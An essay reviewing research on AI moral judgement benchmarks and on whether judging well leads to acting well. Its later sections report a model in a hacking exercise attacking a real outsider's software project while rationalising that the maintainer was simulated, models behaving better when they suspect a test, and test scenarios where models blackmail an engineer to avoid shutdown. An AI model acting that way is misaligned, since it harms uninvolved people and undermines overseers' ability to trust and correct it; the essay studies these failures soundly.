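The text of *MoReBench* gives lower averages for the models' thinking, such as 41.5% for logical process and 77.5% for harmless outcome. These don't match the individual models' scores, which I used for the averages above. In both sets of averages, models did best at avoiding harmful advice and worst at explaining how the considerations fit together.

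The high harmlessness scores are less impressive than they look. In the Himalayan case, both harmlessness criteria describe things an answer should not say, so an empty answer would get full marks on them.

The scores for thinking also call for caution, because companies such as Google and OpenAI tend to publish only summaries of their models' thinking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's thinking satisfied 26.9% of the criteria for logical process, while its final answers satisfied 67.5% of them, more than GPT-5's did. Chiu and colleagues contrast the low score for thinking with the model's success in mathematics and coding competitions, and suggest that logical skill may not transfer easily to ethics. Given the higher score for its answers, it seems likelier that the summaries left out much of the reasoning.

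When the researchers replaced a model's thinking with a philosopher's argument for the other option, three models changed their choices 81% to 92% of the time. When the argument supported the option the model had already picked, the choice changed at most 10% of the time. The thinking therefore seems to influence the choice, so it is worth scoring for models that show it in full.

In a smaller set of 150 examples, models had to reason within one moral theory. Their thinking scored 65.9 for Kant's theory and 64.8 for utilitarianism, but 56.7 for David Gauthier's less famous theory, which holds that moral rules are those self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. Models may have scored lower on Gauthier's theory because their training data included less about it than about Kant's.

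### Are these scores low?

An average of 72 for final answers is hard to interpret without knowing what a good human adviser would score. Chiu and colleagues collected some evidence on this while checking their criteria. They asked experts to write good, middling and deliberately poor answers, each about 500 words long, to 30 cases, and the scores separated the three levels. A second group wrote good answers that argued for the opposite choice. These averaged 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the first group's good answers, so the criteria don't seem to favour either side.

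It isn't clear whether those figures come straight from the formula or had already been converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If they hadn't been converted, they correspond to about 77 out of 100, close to the 77.6 that the best model's final answers scored. If they had, the experts scored 53 and 55, well below the average model. Either way, the best models did at least as well as the experts in moral philosophy. But the models' answers averaged nearly 5,000 characters, and 500 words is only about 3,000, so the models had more room to mention things.

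Length matters a good deal on this test. In the GPT-5 and Gemini families, the medium-sized model scored highest for its thinking, and in the other three families the smallest model did. Chiu and colleagues suspect that small models happen to meet more criteria because they have to write out steps that large models can do without writing them down. They also calculated a score per 1,000 characters, and on this measure the largest model came first in four of the five families.

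This correction is too crude to settle anything. A model whose answers averaged 100 characters and scored 25 would end up with 250.

The researchers also compared the scores for thinking with measures of user preference, general reasoning, mathematics and coding. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, and they concluded that success on those tests can't predict moral reasoning. The correlations for final answers were a little higher, from −0.115 to 0.429. With only 14 models, even a correlation of 0.5 could easily arise by chance. The results rule out a very close relationship, but a moderate one could still exist.

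### Giving the models the philosophers' task

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, argues that *MoReBench* makes models look worse than they are. The philosophers had to list everything a good answer might cover, while the models had to write an answer. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to list criteria for 100 of the cases. The same marker, GPT-oss-120b, then judged whether each human criterion made the same underlying point as an item in the model's list.

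The models' lists captured between 81% and 89% of the human criteria by weight. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 89.0%, and GPT-5.4 captured 88.0%.

This is good evidence that models know most of the considerations that philosophers think of. But Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured 85.7%, while the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 83.6%. Either listing considerations is easy or the marker was too quick to count two points as the same. A cruder check in the same paper compared the wording of the criteria across all 500 public cases and found a close match for only 53.5% of the humans' points. That check misses points that the two sides phrased differently, so the true share that models captured is probably somewhere between 53.5% and the marker's figure.

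Zhu and Lazar also looked for points that only one side had made. In one case, a music journalist called Alex must decide whether to write an anniversary article about a favourite band after allegations against its singer. The points that the other band members may be blameless, and that someone else might write the article if Alex refused, appeared only in the human list, while the points that a lifelong fan has a conflict of interest, and that Alex could consult an editor, appeared only in GPT-5.4's.

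Across 11 models and 100 cases, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's list and 2,542 only in the human one. The cases were chosen because the humans seemed to have the most points of their own in them, so this comparison favoured the humans. However, nearly half of the models' extra points concerned practical wisdom or the way an answer frames the problem, for example whether it connects its reasoning to its conclusion. An examiner could add such points to the list for any case without reading the case.

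### Rewriting the criteria

The models' final answers still satisfied only about 70% of the human criteria, even though the models seemed to know most of what was in them. Zhu and Lazar attribute this to how the criteria were worded. In one case, a student wants to take a German shepherd to college. A human criterion required the answer to assess "honestly" whether a small dormitory room is a suitable and humane home for a large, active dog. GPT-5.4's answer failed this criterion but met a matching model-written one about whether the dog would do well in a dormitory or on campus. Across 5,181 such pairs of criteria, answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the model-written ones.

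Chiu and colleagues told their experts to write criteria that most good answers would meet, whatever their line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 human-written criteria in the public cases against this rule and rewrite those that broke it. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria. Under the revised criteria, the mean score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

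Some of the changes seem fair. One criterion originally required an answer to explain that refusing medication would leave the user's therapist with "an unclear path forward", which a good adviser could easily leave out. The new version requires the answer to address the practical implications of refusing, including the effect on later treatment.

But the new version is also much easier to satisfy, and the same seems to be true of the rewritten criteria in general. In a check on five models, the three larger ones satisfied 58.5% of the changed criteria before the rewriting and 96.3% after it, compared with about 87% of the criteria that had needed no change. The changed criteria became easier than the others, which one would not expect if the rewriting had only removed unfair obstacles, so part of the rise from 70.9 to 89.3 probably comes from lower standards.

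AI models also did every part of this work, with one proposing the changes, another approving them and a third marking the answers. Zhu and Lazar did check whether the result depended on one model's judgement, by having three models from different companies judge criteria written by humans and by 14 AI models. All three rated the human criteria the least general, but they unanimously judged only 23.8% of them too narrow. A stricter rule for rewriting would have changed far fewer than 44% of the criteria and presumably raised the scores less. Philosophers could settle the matter by judging a sample of the old and new criteria without knowing which were which.

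Small models also scored nearly as well as large ones. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models have the moral knowledge the test requires. It could equally mean that the test has become too easy to distinguish models with more ethical competence from those with less.

### Matching the public in the Moral Machine

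In the Moral Machine experiment, people in 233 countries made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) measured how closely AI models match the public's choices and whether larger models match them better. He tested 75 configurations, counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two. The models ranged in size from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

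Each configuration judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas that varied nine factors, including the characters' age, number and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much changing it altered the chance that the model would spare someone. This gave nine numbers for each model and nine for the public, and he measured the distance between them as one would between two points on a map. Suppose there were only two factors, and that the public's numbers were 0.5 for sparing humans over pets and 0.3 for sparing the young over the old. A model with 0.8 and 0.7 would be at a distance of

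√(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5

Larger models were closer to the public. If D is the distance and S is the model's size, the best fit was

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21% (10^(−0.10) ≈ 0.79). Halving the distance would require a model roughly a thousand times larger (about 2^10). Model size accounted for half of the variation in the distances on a logarithmic scale.

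Extended reasoning also helped, mostly in small models. According to the fitted equation, it brings a model with 1 billion parameters about 30% closer to the public and one with 100 billion about 9% closer, but makes almost no difference at 1 trillion.

The sizes of the GPT and Claude models are outsiders' estimates, since the makers don't publish the figures. Most of the people in the experiment were from Western countries. In experiments with self-driving cars, Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the options can reverse a model's preferences, so some of the distance for small models may be noise rather than disagreement.

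It is also doubtful that a smaller distance means better ethics. The nine factors include social status and physical fitness. If the public prefers to spare high-status people, a model that gives every life equal weight scores worse. Most hospitals would want to replace an ethics adviser who was readier to warn Maria because she was a company director, even though that adviser would be closer to such a public's preferences.

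### Principled language

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) applies Kohlberg's six stages of moral development to models' explanations of their judgements. The models averaged stage 5.20 with a plain prompt and 5.61 when asked to play a moral philosopher, though the differences between prompts weren't statistically significant. Few of Kohlberg's interviewees reached stage 5, so ordinary language models score higher than nearly all of them on this measure.

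A more likely explanation is that the models were trained on a great deal of moral philosophy and write in its style. Model size alone explained 27% of the variation in their average stage. Adding measures of language, such as sentence complexity and density of meaning, raised this to 68%. Models whose writing fell below a certain density gave Stage 6 answers less than 10% of the time, while those above it did so over 40% of the time. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* concludes that larger models score higher because of richer rhetoric, not deeper moral thinking.

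The statistics alone don't establish this, because a principled argument may need dense sentences. For example, it would be hard to explain in only short words what people would agree to if they didn't know their place in society. A better test would be to rewrite Stage 6 answers in plain language and Stage 2 answers in grand language, then see whether the scores depended on the argument or the style.

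### Why the results disagree

The choice of test can change how models compare. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, gave three models two older tests. On Moral Stories, where a model picks the more moral of two actions, GPT-5 got 98.8%, Llama 3.3 70B got 74.8% and Qwen2.5 72B got 49.9%. On Social Chemistry 101, where a model rates behaviour from very bad to very good, all three got between 50% and 57%. The first test alone would suggest that ability matters enormously, but the second shows little difference between the models. Qwen's score on Moral Stories is no better than random guessing, which is odd for a model of that size and may reflect a problem with the format.

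Scores also depend on how the model is asked to answer. Huang and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to work through 100 moral questions in four steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at it from several perspectives, and put it all together. Accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.8%. The steps didn't help when the models had to stick to a single moral theory. This is modest evidence that splitting a moral problem into steps can improve a model's judgement, provided the model can still draw on any kind of reason at each step.

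The larger studies also measure different things.

| Study | What earns a good score | Relation to ability or size |
|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, on ETHICS | Knowing which answers people accept | Correlation of 0.82 with capability |
| *MoReBench*, on thinking | Writing down the reasons that experts listed | Correlations of −0.25 to 0.22 with other tests |
| Takemoto | Sharing the public's preferences | Correlation of −0.73 between size and distance |

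Models get moral knowledge from their training text, and more capable models have generally learned more from it. Visible reasoning depends partly on how much a model writes and how much of its reasoning its developer publishes, neither of which has much to do with ability. Agreement with popular preference would improve with ability only as far as a model had a reason to copy the public. A model trained to treat people equally might agree with the public less as it got better at treating people equally.

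Another likely cause is the choice of models. Ren and colleagues compared models that ranged from barely coherent to among the best open models of early 2024. Chiu and colleagues compared 14 reasoning models from 2025, all of them fairly strong. A narrower range makes any correlation smaller, just as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players. If a correlation is r among all models, and a researcher tests a group whose ability varies only u times as much, the correlation in that group will be about

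r · u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If r is 0.8 and u is one third, this comes to 0.41. So a test could depend heavily on ability and still produce correlations like those for the final answers on *MoReBench*.

The figures from Zhu and Lazar support this explanation. On the original criteria, four older small models scored 53.5 to 58.4 and three frontier models scored 68.2 to 71.9, so ability clearly made a difference over that wider range. But two newer small models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 9B, scored 69.7 and 72.4, about the same as the frontier models. Gemma 3 4B is smaller than three of the four older models, so its higher score probably comes from better training, not size. Scores on this test therefore seem to rise with general ability up to a point that a good small model can now reach, and then level off.

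Scores might level off because there is little more to know about such cases, or because better answers can't score higher on a checklist. Harder cases could help decide between these explanations. In nearly all the test cases, the writer has already picked out what matters, and experiments by Kilov and colleagues suggest that models may do worse when nobody has. The newest models in these studies, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are also no longer the strongest. Researchers could give models ranging from the weakest to the newest long, untidy case files like the one on Josef and Maria, and have experienced ethics advisers mark the answers without knowing their source. If the strongest models again did better than the rest, that would mean the checklists had caused the levelling off.

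## Does judging well lead to acting well?

An ethics adviser could write a perfect answer about Josef and Maria and then withhold it because Josef frightens her. Most tests of ethics would miss this failure, because they score what people and AI models say about a case. How much this omission matters depends on how closely judgement and conduct are linked, and on whether ethical competence should include conduct.

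### Deliberate mistakes

The philosopher Philippa Foot contrasted virtues with skills by how we judge deliberate mistakes. A summary of her essay *Virtues and Vices* gives the example of someone who misspells a word on purpose, perhaps to illustrate a point. "I did it deliberately" is a good defence of their spelling, but it is no defence for someone who has acted unjustly or uncharitably.

Suppose the adviser is an old friend of Josef's. She thinks the doctors ought to write to Maria's doctor, but she lies and tells them that the law forbids it. The hospital now has reason to distrust her, but her skill is fine. If she had honestly misread the law, the hospital would have had reason to doubt her skill instead.

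Gilbert Ryle, who popularized the distinction between knowing how and knowing that, came to a similar view. In *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, Dougherty (2020) argues that Ryle was interested in know-how partly because of the ancient question of whether virtue is a kind of knowledge. According to *Skill and Virtue after 'Know-How'*, Ryle hoped that virtue would turn out to be a kind of skill, but gave up this idea because he thought virtue needs a kind of care that skill doesn't.

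Ryle wrote an essay about forgetting the difference between right and wrong. Midgley (1996) explains in *Can education be moral* that anyone can forget the difference between wasp stings and bee stings, but forgetting the difference between right and wrong would be strange. An adviser who has stopped caring about patients hasn't forgotten anything, and would probably do as well in the certification exam as when she qualified. According to *An Inculcated Caring* (2022), Ryle concluded that moral knowledge, or an important part of it, is a third kind of knowledge.

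Julia Annas's view of virtue as a skill suggests a partial reply. *Virtue as a skill* explains that ancient philosophers were interested in the intellectual structure of a skill. An adviser who can justify what she does shares that structure with a good carpenter, even though a deliberate mistake counts against her and not against the carpenter. But Annas (2023) acknowledges that the comparison doesn't carry over easily to vice. If virtue were simply a skill, a cruel person would be bad at kindness in the way a beginner is bad at the violin, but many cruel people know exactly what would be kind.

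Foot's contrast applies to acts, but less clearly to test answers. *MoReBench* used deliberately poor answers from experts to check its scoring, and nobody would think worse of the experts for writing them. So moral judgement, at least as tests measure it, is like a skill in a way that conduct is not.

If ethical competence means noticing, judging and responding to what matters, a measure of it has to include conduct. But scores for judgement and conduct shouldn't be averaged. A model with 100 for judgement and 20 for conduct would get the same average as one with 60 for each, though a hospital should worry about them for different reasons. A hospital that only wants a second opinion about Maria mostly needs good judgement, while one that lets a model send letters by itself also needs good conduct.

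### Moral reasoning and behaviour in people

If judgement largely determined conduct, a test of judgement would be nearly enough to measure ethical competence. In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed research on the link between moral reasoning and behaviour. Most of the studies reported that people with more advanced moral reasoning behaved better, though the strength of the link varied a good deal.

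Counting the studies that find a link shows its direction better than its strength. Suppose scores for moral reasoning and honesty have a correlation of 0.3. A large study would almost certainly detect this. But if both scores follow bell curves, the better reasoner of two random people would be the more honest one only about 60% of the time. Moral reasoning scores also rise with education, so part of the link may exist because educated people tend to have easier lives and less to gain from stealing.

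Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust asked American ethics professors, other philosophers and professors in other fields about their views and behaviour on matters such as eating meat, voting and answering students' emails. For some of these, they could also check what people did. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others. Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner later repeated the survey in German-speaking countries and found much the same, except that the ethicists there had stricter views about eating meat and reported acting on them.

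Eating meat is the most informative example because ethicists and their colleagues judge it differently. Where they agree about what is right, nobody would expect them to behave differently. In the American survey, ethicists were more likely to condemn eating meat but not clearly less likely to have eaten it recently. That looks like a real gap between judgement and conduct, though the German-speaking ethicists show that the two can match.

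The surveys can't show how ethicists would have behaved if they had studied something else. Perhaps people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to ethics, in which case studying it might improve their behaviour and still leave them behaving no better than professors in other fields. Whether someone answers emails may also reflect how organised they are more than how ethical they are. And ethics professors may not be especially good judges, since the order of the questions easily affected philosophers' answers in experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman. So the surveys are fairly good evidence that professional training in ethics does little to improve everyday conduct, but weaker evidence that good judgement does little to improve it.

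### Can people with psychopathy tell what is wrong?

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation, and reduced guilt and empathy. People with it often behave badly. If they judge acts as well as anyone else, then good judgement can have almost no effect on conduct. But their conduct may instead result from poor judgement, if they can't tell what is wrong.

*Psychopaths and blame* describes a popular but controversial test of this, first used on children. Researchers ask whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. The first kind of act breaks a convention and the second is a moral wrong.

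In a small study by the psychologist James Blair, people with psychopathy didn't reliably distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. They tended to be too strict, saying that even breaches of convention would be wrong no matter who allowed them. One explanation is that they lack empathy, so they don't notice that hitting hurts somebody and talking in class doesn't. Another is that they wanted to make a good impression. On a test with ten acts of each kind, someone who called all 20 moral wrongs would sound upright but score 50%, no better than guessing.

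Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl addressed this problem in a 2012 study. They had offenders sort acts into the two categories in a task that gave them less to gain by calling every act a moral wrong. The offenders' total psychopathy scores didn't predict how accurately they sorted the acts. This is better evidence than Blair's, and it suggests that many people with psychopathy know which acts are morally wrong.

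According to *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, some earlier experiments with dilemmas found that psychopathy made no difference to people's decisions, while others found that it made them more willing to sacrifice one person for the good of many. The paper itself found that high levels of psychopathic traits altered people's moral choices but not their moral judgments, which is a small version of the gap between judging and acting. However, choosing an option in a dilemma on paper is very different from robbing somebody.

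*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas are too abstract to reveal how psychopathy affects moral judgement, because people can work out an acceptable answer from general principles without feeling anything for the victim. It tested judgements about causing physical harm and causing emotional distress separately, and found that psychopathy affected some of them. The participants were members of the public, and those with high psychopathy scores reported more bullying, threats and use of force to get money or goods.

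Knowing that other people think an act is wrong also differs from thinking it wrong oneself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online experiment in which some Americans said whether they personally found an act acceptable, and others said whether society would. If psychopathy only made people misunderstand society's rules, it should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that psychopathy is linked both to misunderstanding those rules and to having different personal standards.

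People with psychopathy therefore seem to judge somewhat differently from others, but probably not differently enough to explain how they behave. A motivational internalist might reply that they don't sincerely judge the acts wrong and are only reporting what others think. The usual tests can't rule this out, because someone who was only reporting others' views would give the same answers as someone who sincerely held them.

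### A model that attacked anyway

Researchers can copy an AI model while it is doing something wrong, let one copy carry on and ask the other whether the act is wrong, which they can't do with a person in the middle of a robbery.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, did so after an incident in July 2026. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it attacked a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, while stating that the maintainer was simulated. No real-world harm resulted, according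 to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went back to the point just before the attack. To the model's summary of its work so far, they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation where it could not harm anyone, or asked it about the situation.

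With about four additions, the model said more often than not that an attack would cause harm and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it still attacked every time. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 trials. Of the seven models the researchers compared, six often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depended on the question, and it was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

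Part of the explanation may be that the researchers' question raised the issue of harm for the model. When models attacked, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of trials, depending on the model. Ethics exams have the same weakness. They also raise the issue for the model, so a model can judge well on them and still act badly when nobody prompts it to consider the ethics of what it is doing.

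This can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes did raise the issue and then dismissed it for bad reasons. For example, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning", and think the likely motive was to finish the task. Similarly, a human adviser who dreads talking to Josef might persuade herself that Maria must already know.

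Every bad reason pointed the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer really was a person, so a model that concluded this could give good reasons and didn't need bad ones. A reversed test, with a simulated target and a task that was easier to finish if the target was real, would be more convincing. But Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, and it called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on. Neither pattern would be likely if it were simply poor at weighing evidence.

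### Good conduct for other reasons

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how often the models would try to attack an outsider. They examined the models' written reasoning to find out why the models sometimes held back.

| Model | Attempted the attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
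| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores for conduct. But GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might well attack if attacking were easier. The facsimile problem therefore applies to conduct as well as to answers.

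A model's behavior in a test may also depend on whether it suspects it is being tested. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of trials that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers intend. The newer Claude models considered this far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. Suspicion may have had the opposite effect on GPT-6 Astra, which stated in 89% of trials that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it may have treated the attack as harmless.

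Within the older generations, the stronger models attacked more, which fits the negative correlations between capability and conduct on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test. The newer Claude models did not follow this pattern. The attack results all come from hacking exercises, where the model's job is to attack computers and misconduct means attacking the wrong ones. The gap between judgement and conduct might be smaller in a hospital, where harming a patient would not help a model finish its assigned task.

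### Teaching a model to give advice

Models with good judgement can still act badly, but better judgement might improve their conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models, using three fictional situations in which a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In the blackmail case, the model learns that an engineer about to shut it down is having an affair.

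Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials on average. The researchers trained copies of it on different sets of examples and ran the tests again.

| Training examples | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| The AI resists a similar temptation | 15% |
| The AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| The AI advises a person with a dilemma, in unrevised answers | 19% |
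| The AI advises a person with a dilemma, in carefully revised answers | About 1% |

Training on the advice in the last row worked as well as training on the larger set of temptations, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in the advice examples only talks to someone and never has to act. The copy trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on temptations like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on temptations of this kind, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

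This is the best evidence that training in moral judgement can improve conduct, but the advice examples used in training resembled the tests. In the examples, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight, and the AI in the tests faces much the same choice. Nobody knows whether training on advice about, say, dividing an inheritance fairly would have reduced blackmail.

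It is also unclear whether the training improved the model's judgement. The revised answers followed Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, more closely than the unrevised ones. Training on them may have taught the model what to care about as much as how to reason. Two other results support this explanation. Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs that behave well, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The model also misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Its ability to reason about blackmail presumably doesn't depend on its name, but the character it plays might. Ryle would probably have said that the training worked by teaching the model to care.

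Before the training, a typical blackmailing model already recognised that using the affair might count as blackmail, but went ahead because it put its assigned goal first. After training on advice, it called the same act manipulative and unethical, and accepted the shutdown. So after training, the model gave more weight to a moral problem it had already noticed.

### When training carries over

Other evidence on how far such training generalises is mixed. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, had investigated several recent incidents, and people who investigate failures see more of them. His account is still a good reason not to expect the advice training to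 work everywhere.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports better results. AI agents designed training against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods greatly reduced each problem, and the improvement carried over to a test that the agents hadn't trained on, to long simulated conversations and to larger models. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, with up to eight hours each, designed less effective methods.

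These results are compatible if breadth matters. The agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues had to improve results on several tests of a problem at once, so a trick that worked on only one test would have helped little. Similarly, when Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations that didn't require them, the model's conduct in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests improved faster. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its examples of good behaviour had been chats without tools. The model seems to have learned to behave well in conversation, but then treated tasks with tools as a different kind of situation. Järviniemi and colleagues similarly suggest that Mythos 5's training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks.

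Background knowledge may help too. Anthropic's *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that teaching models the content of the document describing how they should behave improves how they generalise from later training. In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less. But these models had generally been trained on more documents about it, and that training may have improved their memory and their conduct separately.

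Conduct differs most from judgement when someone has a task to finish or something to gain and nobody raises the moral question. Training in judgement is most likely to improve conduct if it includes the reasons for acting well, exposes the person or model to temptations like those they will meet, and covers the setting in which they will have to act. The ethics professors' training gave them plenty of reasons but little practice at refusing meat. For the hospital's adviser, this suggests rehearsing the conversation with Josef as well as writing about it, preferably with a colleague who will shout as Josef might.

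## Does high intelligence include being good at ethics?

The claim that a very intelligent machine would be good at ethics could mean that it would judge moral questions well, or that it would want to do what is right. These two claims need separate arguments, because a system could have either quality without the other. The table shows the four possibilities for a system that advises the doctors about Maria, assuming that they ought to send her doctor the letter that doesn't name its source.

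| | Moved by its judgement | Not moved by its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Judges well | Concludes that the doctors should send the letter, and recommends it | Reaches the same conclusion, but recommends silence because the hospital rewards it for avoiding complaints |
| Judges badly | Concludes that doctors must never break a confidence, and recommends silence | Reaches the same conclusion, but recommends the letter because the hospital earns money from referrals |

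The system that judges badly and ignores its own judgement gives the right advice, but only because of how the hospital makes money. If intelligence improves only judgement, a more intelligent system might move from the bottom row to the top, but it would stay in the same column.

### What people expect of clever machines

Many people seem to expect intelligence to improve both judgement and motives. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, most of them British. In the main studies, participants read about a man or an AI described as very intelligent, very unintelligent, or made far more intelligent by a breakthrough. They rated the more intelligent agents as more moral, whether human or AI.

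In the later studies, the researchers told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. They asked separately about moral understanding, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and be fair. In the last study, 365 people moved sliders between −50 and +50 to show how a breakthrough in intelligence had changed the agent. For OmegaAI, the average expected change was 1.25 standard deviations above zero for understanding and 0.92 for motivation. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 89% of people expected its moral understanding to improve and 82% expected its moral motivation to improve.

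Although this is good evidence about what people believe, it is weak evidence about machines. The participants knew nothing about OmegaAI's goals, so they probably relied on their experience of people. However clever people are, they have similar bodies and needs, and they usually grow up among others who teach them to behave. An AI system may share none of this.

People also connect the two qualities when they see no reason to. Myers and Everett describe experiments by Stellar and Willer (2018), in which people judged those who had done something immoral to be less competent, even while saying that moral character should be irrelevant to job performance. This habit would lead people to trust OmegaAI's motives whether or not intelligence improves motives. The intuition also isn't very stable, since in another study Myers and Everett cite, people associated superhuman cognitive ability with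 immorality when a human had gained it through neurotechnology.

Experience with chatbots doesn't do much to settle whether high intelligence includes being good at ethics. More capable models do tend to agree more with human moral judgements on some tests, but Myers and Everett attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, which a developer could skip. Still, they go too far when they call the link a "moral illusion", because a more capable machine probably does understand moral norms better, and its developers have reasons to make it behave well. The participants had less reason to assume that a machine that gets better at reaching its goals will also get better goals.

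### Is ethics a cognitive pursuit?

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would make good ethical judgments is a single remark in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) that a superintelligence could outdo people at ethics "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". He meant that it would give more accurate answers to any ethical question whose correct answer people can reach by reasoning and weighing evidence. This is close to being true by definition, since he defined a superintelligence as vastly better than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". The argument's importance therefore depends on how much of ethics can be settled by reasoning and evidence.

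High intelligence includes much of what the adviser does. A superintelligence would estimate Maria's risk better than a geneticist, predict Josef's reaction better than his doctors, and notice if its advice contradicted what it had said about another patient. Intelligence and moral judgement may also be more deeply connected. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other. If so, it would be hard to build a system that was excellent at one but very bad at the other. Railton's evidence includes cognitive deficits in people with psychopathy, but findings conflict on how poor their moral judgement is.

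It is less clear that Bostrom's condition holds for deciding how much Maria's health should count against Josef's confidentiality. Some philosophers have explained how there could be an answer to find by comparing moral knowledge to mathematics. People can know that seven is prime by thinking alone. The British philosopher W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that basic moral principles, such as the duty to keep promises, are self-evident in the same way as mathematical axioms. Perhaps thinking alone can discover truths about duties too, in which case a mind far better than ours at mathematics should also be better at ethics.

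However, mathematicians can check each other's proofs, and they accept even a surprising theorem if they can't find a mistake. But if the adviser's principle validly implies that doctors must warn even a sister who has asked not to know, her colleagues will probably reject the principle. Mathematicians sometimes abandon axioms too, as they did when Bertrand Russell showed in the early 1900s that a plausible assumption about sets led to a contradiction. They have to give something up when they find a contradiction, though, whereas an ethicist can accept an unpleasant conclusion and keep her principle.

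Geometry raises a different problem. Euclid's assumption about parallel lines seemed obviously true for two thousand years, until nineteenth-century mathematicians found consistent geometries without it. They could study both kinds without having to choose between them. A brilliant moral reasoner might likewise find several consistent moral codes and work out exactly what each one implies, but the doctors would still have to decide whether to send the letter.

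Ross's own view limits the comparison. He thought that only general principles are self-evident, and that when two of them conflict, as in Maria's case, people can have no more than a probable opinion about what to do. Even if he was right about axioms, a superintelligence might be certain about the principles, which hardly anyone disputes, and have only a better-informed opinion about her case.

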